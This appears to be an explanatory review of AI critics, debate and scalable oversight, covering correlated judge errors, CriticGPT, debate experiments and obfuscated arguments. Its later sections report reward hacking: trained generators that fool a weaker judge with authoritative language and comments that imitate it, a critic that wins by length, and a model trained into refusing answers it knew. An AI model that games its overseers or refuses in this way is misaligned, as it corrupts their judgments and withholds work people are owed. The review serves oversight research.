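Shared errors are a more serious problem because they favour particular wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, which 71 of the models answered, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, which 349 models answered, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

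Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper found cases where the models agreed because the question was flawed.

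A critic that checks an answer by solving the problem itself, and accepts the answer if the two match, will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If the critic gets half of the questions that the solver gets wrong wrong too, and gives the same wrong answer as the solver on 60% of those, its false-positive rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If both models picked at random among three wrong options when they erred, the rate would be 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 17%.

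Shared errors also limit the value of a second critic. Take 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are correct, and a critic that accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The system now adds a second critic and keeps only the candidates that both accept. If the second critic has the same TPR and FPR, the chance that both accept a wrong candidate is

$$\text{FPR}^2 + \rho\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})$$

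where ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong candidates, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The same formula with TPR in place of FPR applies to correct candidates.

| Critics | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic alone | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Equally good second critic, ρ = 0 | 162 | 72 | 69% |
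| Equally good second critic, ρ = 0.5 | 171 | 156 | 52% |
| Equally good second critic, ρ = 1 | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Weaker second critic (TPR 80%, FPR 40%), ρ = 0 | 144 | 96 | 60% |

A correlation of one half removes almost two thirds of the gain. The weaker critic in the last row makes more mistakes, but they are independent of the first critic's, so adding it gives better precision than adding a critic as good as the first whose mistakes have a correlation of one half with the first's.

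Real critics are unlikely to be fully independent. Iyengar's eight judges, for example, often accepted the same wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Those models are often also better, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

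Lu and colleagues tested how using a different model as the critic affects the selection of answers, using 37 open models and nine kinds of task. They measured a critic's value as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 critics, this gain was largest when they judged answers from other model families, smaller within their own family, and close to zero on their own answers. Critics accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

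Part of this pattern probably reflects the strength of the generators. A generator that is right 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points, while one that is right 30% of the time can gain up to 70. When a strong model judges itself, the generator is also strong, but the other families include many weaker models, which have more room to improve and make errors that are easier to catch. The results support choosing a critic that differs from the generator, but the difference alone probably contributes less than they suggest.

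A small test in *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) shows that combining critics from different companies does not guarantee better judgments. Panels of three critics judged 100 correct programs and 100 with planted bugs by majority vote. Every panel rejected 98 of the faulty programs, but they differed on the correct ones. Three identical calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, with randomness turned off, amounted to a single vote and accepted only 49. Haiku with two larger Claude models accepted 73, while Haiku with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B accepted 53. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B were weaker than the larger Claude models, which may explain the mixed panel's result. Some of the "correct" programs had real bugs that their tests missed.

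### Does the critic have to be able to solve the problem?

Using a different model as the critic does not always help. Lu and colleagues found that critics helped more with sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where checking is easier than solving, than with questions of fact. Judging an answer about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as answering the question.

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a model's ability to judge answers to a question depends on its ability to answer that question itself. They collected 1,200 language-model answers that people had marked for correctness, and wrote a new set of finance questions, such as how three methods of reporting ownership between companies differ. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them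 a reference answer written by a person brought their verdicts much closer to the human marks.

A reference answer helps because the critic only has to compare the candidate's answer with it. But people seldom have a reference for a new problem, and one written by the critic would contain the critic's mistakes. The finding is therefore most useful for repeated tasks, where an expert can write one answer and use it to judge hundreds of candidates.

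Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee a correct verdict on a proposed solution. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check Game of 24 formulas that were all correct. It calculated the value as 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so in some cases it got 24 and still rejected the formula.

The solver's strength also matters. Pandit and colleagues found that errors in Claude Sonnet 4's proofs were easier to catch than those in proofs by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Sonnet could not reliably find the stronger models' errors. This makes evidence of self-preference hard to interpret. Gemini missed errors in its own proofs, for example, which may be because it favored its own work or because those errors were harder to catch.

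Kim and colleagues found that their judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models and underestimated that of stronger ones. This seems to be the opposite result, but it can happen even if a judge's error rates are the same for every model. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would estimate 48% accuracy for a model that is right 30% of the time, and 84% for one that is right 90% of the time. The weaker model's estimate is too high because it gives the judge more wrong answers to accept by mistake.

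### Choosing a critic

A single critic's accuracy on the solver's actual mistakes matters more than which company trained it. A strong model in a fresh context is a better choice than a weak model from another company. If two critics are about equally accurate, the one less like the solver is safer, particularly if the solver is a reasoning model that has already checked its own work.

The second critic should reject wrong answers that the first one accepts. The simplest test is to give both critics the same 100 candidates known to be wrong and count how many both accept. In the example with two equally good critics, both would accept about 9 if their errors were independent and about 20 if their errors had a correlation of one half. That difference is large enough to show up in most samples of 100. The designer also has to check how many correct candidates the pair rejects, since two critics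 that reject everything would pass the first test.

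## Can critics help people or weaker models oversee work they cannot check?

Testing whether two critics share errors requires candidates already known to be wrong, which nobody can supply when no available expert can check the work. Someone still has to decide whether to accept that work, and scalable oversight methods are meant for this situation. Critics are an obvious method to try, because a person who would never find the flaw in a program may be able to confirm it once a critic has named the line and an input that breaks it.

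### How researchers test oversight

As in other tests of critics, researchers use questions with known answers and withhold those answers from the judge. In one design, called sandwiching, the model is more able than a group of non-experts but less able than a group of experts, and the non-experts use the model to try to match the experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses a cheaper version that replaces the experts with an answer key and the non-experts with a weak language model.

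The researchers have to create the judge's disadvantage. They may hide a source text from the judge, choose a smaller model, or recruit people who don't know the subject. They then use one of three set-ups:

- A critic comments on a piece of work, and a person reads the work and the comments and decides.
- In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. The judge can often ask questions.
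- In debate, a second model can argue against the answer before the judge decides.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

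A useful set-up should beat the judge working alone. Beating consultancy is weaker evidence because consultancy can be very easy to beat. Researchers often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who contributes nothing and always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50%. The same judge scores 84% if the consultant instead picks its own side and is right 84% of the time.

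### Critiques shown to people, 2022 and 2024

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a GPT-3-style model to criticise short summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit them. Those with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

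To test whether the lists were longer simply because people accepted whatever the model suggested, Saunders and colleagues had other people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who wrote these summaries also judged 71% of the readers' assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

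With help, readers listed more criticisms and about the same share were valid, so the number of invalid ones also grew. For each misleading summary, readers made an average of 0.96 valid criticisms with help and 0.62 without. The published shares imply that invalid criticisms rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The model also seemed to recognise flaws it did not explain. Saunders and colleagues compared its ability to tell that an answer was flawed with its ability to name the flaw in a critique, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. This limits how much critiques can help people, because a warning that doesn't name the flaw gives them nothing to check.

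Two years later, OpenAI tried the same idea on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to write critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded their changes. They then rated critiques of the altered code, partly by whether they caught the known bug. Knowing the bug made it much easier to rate critiques consistently.

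One task asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with the folder's path. CriticGPT objected that files in a similarly named folder could pass this check. For example, the path of a file in "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir". A reader who missed the problem can confirm it in seconds after reading the objection.

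CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when reviewing the code themselves. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think that some people could have done better than the model, but that the contractors were typical of those whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each one.

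The model also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some of them and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were:

- much more complete than those by people working alone, but with more false or trivial complaints;
- about as complete as CriticGPT's own reviews, but with fewer such complaints.

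The person therefore helped most by filtering out problems that CriticGPT had invented. No setting of CriticGPT alone matched the team at both finding real problems and avoiding invented ones, because making it list more problems also made it invent more.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that low. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers find problems, because the critic had also selected the answers most likely to contain one.

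These results are dated, since they come from models released by 2024 and from summaries and short pieces of code. A supervisor also needs to know how often an invented bug would lead someone to reject a correct program. The results don't show this, because both of the code sets used to compare people, critics and teams contained only programs with known bugs.

### Why early debate experiments disagreed

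Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. In the debates behind the main results, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for different answers over three rounds, quoting the story as they went. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The table shows the share of questions for which judges chose the correct answer from two options.

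| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge with the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed most of the gap. Debaters who were more persuasive made the judge more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

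These debates gave the judge evidence that was otherwise unavailable. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. By contrast, a mathematician judging a proof can read the whole proof, and the difficulty is telling whether it is correct.

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with nine sets of questions, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters. When only the debaters could read the article, judges again did better with debate than without it, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. But every judge did better when given the article than with debate.

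When nothing was hidden on text questions in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse.

Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The judge was then about as likely to agree with a wrong answer as with a right one (its TPR and FPR were nearly equal), so its agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was correct. In debates where one side defended its own choice, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

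Debate can help even when it does not raise the judge's overall accuracy. In an invented example, a model is right 84% of the time. After consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of its answers, right or wrong. After debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is about 80% in both cases, but the share of accepted answers that are correct is 84% after consultancy and 90% after debate. This difference matters if people will act on accepted answers or use them to train a model.

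### When the critic is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports the most informative recent test without hidden evidence. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. Neither setup requires a model to argue for an answer it would not choose, so consultancy does not start at a disadvantage.

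Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, in which a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Tests or a known grid gave the ground truth. They scored the judge by macro-F1:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{F_1(\text{correct}) + F_1(\text{wrong})}{2}$$

F<sub>1</sub>(correct) is the F1 score for identifying correct solutions, F<sub>1</sub>(wrong) is the same score for identifying wrong ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that accepts 60 of 75 correct solutions and 10 of 25 wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 69%. A judge that accepts all 100 has a macro-F1 of 43%, because its F<sub>1</sub>(wrong) is zero.

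The table gives the change from consultancy to debate in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own, based on a review of transcripts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
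| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The 14-point gain for Qwen3.5-122B was partly due to a prompt that told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example itself. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain fell to 7.3 points.

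Where debate helped, it mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A proposer's explanation makes any solution look more convincing. A critic can counter that explanation with an input that makes the program fail, or with a grid that the proposed rule does not fit.

Claude Opus 4.5 was instead too strict when it saw only the solution. Adding the critic's first message raised its acceptance rate by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

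Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. In the two pairings where debate brought no gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. GPT-OSS-20B did some checking in 82% of the reviewed consultancies but only 31% of the debates, where it tended to summarise the two sides instead. A larger gap between how well a model solves problems and how well it checks solutions did not predict where debate would help, since every pairing had such a gap.

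Where debate helped, a long exchange was unnecessary, because judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. More argument from the proposer's side did not give the same benefit as a critic. In tests on two code pairings, adding a second consultant with its own solution produced no significant gain in one pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the other.

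Improving the judge helped almost as much as adding a critic. When Qwen3.5-122B judged code from its own model family, macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 69% to 81%, and debate added only 3 more points. In the pairings where debate helped, the weak judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The judge was in effect passing on the critic's verdict, so someone who trusted the larger model could have asked it directly. A weak judge is most valuable when the critic may be wrong or dishonest, but none of these critics was trying to mislead anyone.

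Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can only suggest a rule. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the data cannot show which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models and included both grid pairings, so task difficulty or general model ability could explain part of the pattern.

### People who lack knowledge, and models that have it

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people judge debates on subjects they knew little about. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned sides, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false general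 belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed.

The study had 507 human participants across five set-ups. In the one where a single person judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct choices by 92 people). With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Scores rose by a statistically significant amount after debate, but the final result was modest. Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 people the standard error is about 5 points. After the exchange, the debate group led the consultancy group by only 9 points, a difference with a standard error of about 8. The debate group had also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve.

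Results from another group, whose members read a debate and then discussed it with one another, give some further support. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, although this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Discussion did not raise it further. Combining the individual votes without discussion, and giving confident people more weight, raised the accuracy of group decisions from 45.8% to 65.3%.

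People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. About 61% of people who had read a debate on the question they were judging chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Khan and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with people right 94% of the time on the 65% of questions where they were most confident. A supervisor could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for more review.

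Model judges did not improve consistently. When the models were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues told the models to adopt a true or false belief before the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly, but the other large models did not.

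The paper's title overstates how much the contrast between people and models reflects judging ability. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate. Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were. The models that started with false beliefs had been prompted to hold them, and may have kept them only because they were following the prompt.

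### What the judge was missing

The results of the four debate experiments are easier to reconcile given what the judges lacked in each. Khan and colleagues' judges did not have the story, but verified quotations gave them the important parts. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study lacked facts, which the debaters could state but not prove because no program verified their claims. That may be one reason the human judges' final accuracy was so much lower than in the story experiments.

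Elasky and colleagues' judges had all the evidence but did not always see what was wrong with it. A good critic could turn a difficult question (is this program correct?) into an easier one (does it fail on this input?). Many of Kenton and colleagues' questions had no such easy test. A judge who doesn't know a fact about chemistry gains little from hearing two models disagree about it. Kenton and colleagues' debaters also had to take opposite sides, so when one argued for the right answer, the other had to argue against it. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a right answer.

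Other differences make it impossible to isolate one cause. The models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, the baselines differed, and some studies measured whether a judge chose correctly between two answers, while others measured whether it correctly accepted or rejected a single answer. None of the four studies trained models to win debates, and such training could teach them new ways to persuade a judge.

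### Errors that nobody can point to

The main theoretical objection to debate is that a false argument can be too long to refute. Barnes and Christiano raised it in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

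In a recursive debate, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims. The opponent picks one to attack, the debater splits that one too, and so on until they reach a claim the judge can check. This works only if the opponent knows which claim to attack.

For example, suppose N is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest debater argues that N is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to √N into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of N. Only the claim about the range containing the smaller prime is false. A fast test can show that N is not prime without finding a factor, so the honest opponent knows that one claim must be false. But if N is large enough, no practical method will find which one, and challenging a claim at random has only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

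In this case the honest debater could show the judge the fast test. The objection matters for questions where no such shortcut exists or the judge would not understand it. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent cannot locate an error, a dishonest debater can win by obfuscating. But if the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that it contains an error somewhere, a debater can defeat any long, correct argument by claiming it has an error.

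*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes a theoretical form of debate in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, and a dishonest opponent gains no advantage from having exponentially more. It applies to questions that a step-by-step computation can settle with occasional human judgments. The debaters can narrow their disagreement to a small part of that computation, so the judge needs only a few human judgments to catch a false claim.

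The same three researchers address obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover splits the problem into q smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover can then challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low.

Suppose one of 100 claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. The expected number of false claims is then

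$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}(1-0.99) = 1$$

so the argument as a whole deserves no trust, even though each part looks almost certain. To win a challenge, the prover has to show that some estimate is wrong. But if the prover can't tell the false claim from the others, the claim it picks will be false about one time in a hundred, as the estimator predicted. Hiding the error from everyone therefore no longer helps the prover. The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the overall answer.

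These proofs describe ideal players. Kenton and colleagues point out that debate theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has brought the debaters to their best strategies. Human judges also make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a fallible person checking an argument piece by piece. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true one. If a person wrongly rejects a sound step 1% of the time, a correct argument survives 100 checks only 37% of the time.

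Spot checks work best when any argument for a false conclusion must contain many wrong steps. If only one step in 100 is wrong, checking one step at random finds the error 1% of the time. Obfuscated arguments are built to have as few wrong steps as possible. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People's judgments of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

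A more practical reply is to require the model that answers a question to keep its answer checkable. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) have models criticise one another's answers to mathematical questions. A panel of other models judges each objection. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide whether the objection is right, without having to certify the whole answer. A critic can object that an answer is wrong or that it is too obscure to check with reasonable effort, for example because it asserts an important step without justification. If the judges uphold either objection, the answer fails.

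Under this rule, an obfuscated argument can fail even if nobody finds its error. But a correct answer can also fail if its author cannot explain it clearly enough. An answer that passes may still be wrong, so Marro and colleagues define success relative to the critics, the judges and how much checking they had time to do.

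## What happens when solutions are trained to satisfy the critic?

Most of the error rates in earlier sections were measured on candidates that nobody had optimised to score well with the critic. Those rates can stop applying once a system uses the critic's scores to choose answers or train the generator, because optimisation favours wrong answers that the critic overrates as well as correct ones.

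In a hypothetical example, a generator writes 1,000 answers, 300 of them correct. The critic accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of most wrong ones, but it always accepts one rare kind of wrong answer, which makes up 10 of the 1,000. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts, is therefore 11%. Training on the critic's verdicts will make the rare kind more common, because it is rewarded every time and other answers are rewarded about a third of the time. If the rare kind grows to half of all answers and the rest keep the same proportions, the FPR rises to 63%. The critic then accepts 67% of all answers, up from 35%, while the share that are correct falls from 30% to 15%.

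This is reward hacking, which means gaining a higher score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. It doesn't require intent to deceive. The critic in the example is the same as before, but it now judges different answers.

### Choosing an answer and changing the generator

Best-of-N can only choose among answers the generator already writes. With eight candidates from the original generator, the rare kind would appear in about 8% of sets. Training changes the generator's weights, and each update builds on the last, so an answer that was rare at first can become the usual one.

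Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured both effects with GPT-3-era models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and treated its scores as the true scores. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised generators against these imperfect copies. The scores from the copies kept rising, while the true scores rose and then fell.

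They measured how far optimisation had moved the generator by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original generator writes answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation. For best-of-N, this equals log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.2 for eight candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the true score followed

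$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{training}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α describes the initial gain and β the later damage. With best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

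Training moved the generator much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement. But when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal scores from the imperfect reward model, the methods looked much more alike, and training eventually reached a higher true score. Training can also continue much further past the point where the true score peaks.

Random noise in the scores would not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the critic's score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, both following bell curves with a mean of zero. The expected true score of an answer that the critic scores at x is then

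$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}\,x$$

If the true score and the critic's error have equal variance, the true score still rises with the critic's score, but only half as fast. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score that they observed mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores no longer tracked quality.

A common safeguard is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better true score at the same distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the settings. The safe distance also depends on how much the reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found that the achievable gain grows roughly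 as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model and K is the allowed divergence. Collecting more comparisons helps slowly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

### Which of a critic's errors matter

General-purpose models that act as judges have the same problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases to observe the hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a Qwen3.5-27B judge and added a bonus for answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Training on medical questions with the ordinary judge raised the model's benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1 instead.

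The model exploited the bonus in six of eight combinations of bias and task. In the other two, the favoured feature was probably too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce. A flaw in the critic therefore does damage only if the generator produces answers that trigger it. The critic's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether this will happen. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that training exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often.

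A critic that wrongly rejects good answers can also damage the model trained to satisfy it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia, that were not in the training set. It also knew the capitals of twelve former states that were in the training set, but a strict Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected its answers for eleven of them. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it had not forgotten most of them.

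Errors with no pattern did not spread in this way. When a grader accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule, the model learned those answers for the training questions, but on new questions the grader accepted its wrong answers no more often than chance. A critic's error rate therefore matters less than whether its errors follow a pattern the generator can learn. The loss of the capitals did not show in overall accuracy or in how often the model declined to answer. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because the judges shared the doubt.

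### Google DeepMind's debate-training study

If a generator learns to exploit a judge, a second model might learn to expose the exploit. The debate experiments in the previous section used models that nobody had trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained both sides. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.)

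The generator, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, was trained on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward:

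- **Judge alone.** The generator writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Debate.** A critic reads the solution and writes a critique, and the judge reads both before deciding. The critic is the same model as the generator with a different prompt, and training improves it in both roles.
- **True answers.** A program compares the final answer with the known one.

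The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In a debate, the critic received the rest, so six votes for the solution gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote. In the first two set-ups, the true answers did not affect the reward and were used only to measure what was happening.

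Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when the verdicts are always right, 0 when they are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when they are always wrong.

When the judge was the only source of reward, reward rose throughout training, but accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's scores became less correlated with the truth. The generator learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that imitated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

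With a trained critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate | 74.7% | Roughly level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Roughly level |

At its peak, debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, but this was only two percentage points of accuracy. Kenton and colleagues consider the longer plateau more important. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

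The comparison uses three runs with the judge alone, four debate runs with different settings, and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate and used only half of each batch to improve solutions. Slower training could delay reward hacking even without a critic, so it may explain some of the longer plateau.

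Two simpler remedies did worse than the judge alone. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster. When the generator had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

Hacking may be hard to prevent partly because it is easy to learn. Rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards for true answers did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may work on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that errors spread only when they form a pattern.

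### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic rewarded for winning can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report on the team's blog that accuracy then collapsed. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though it leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

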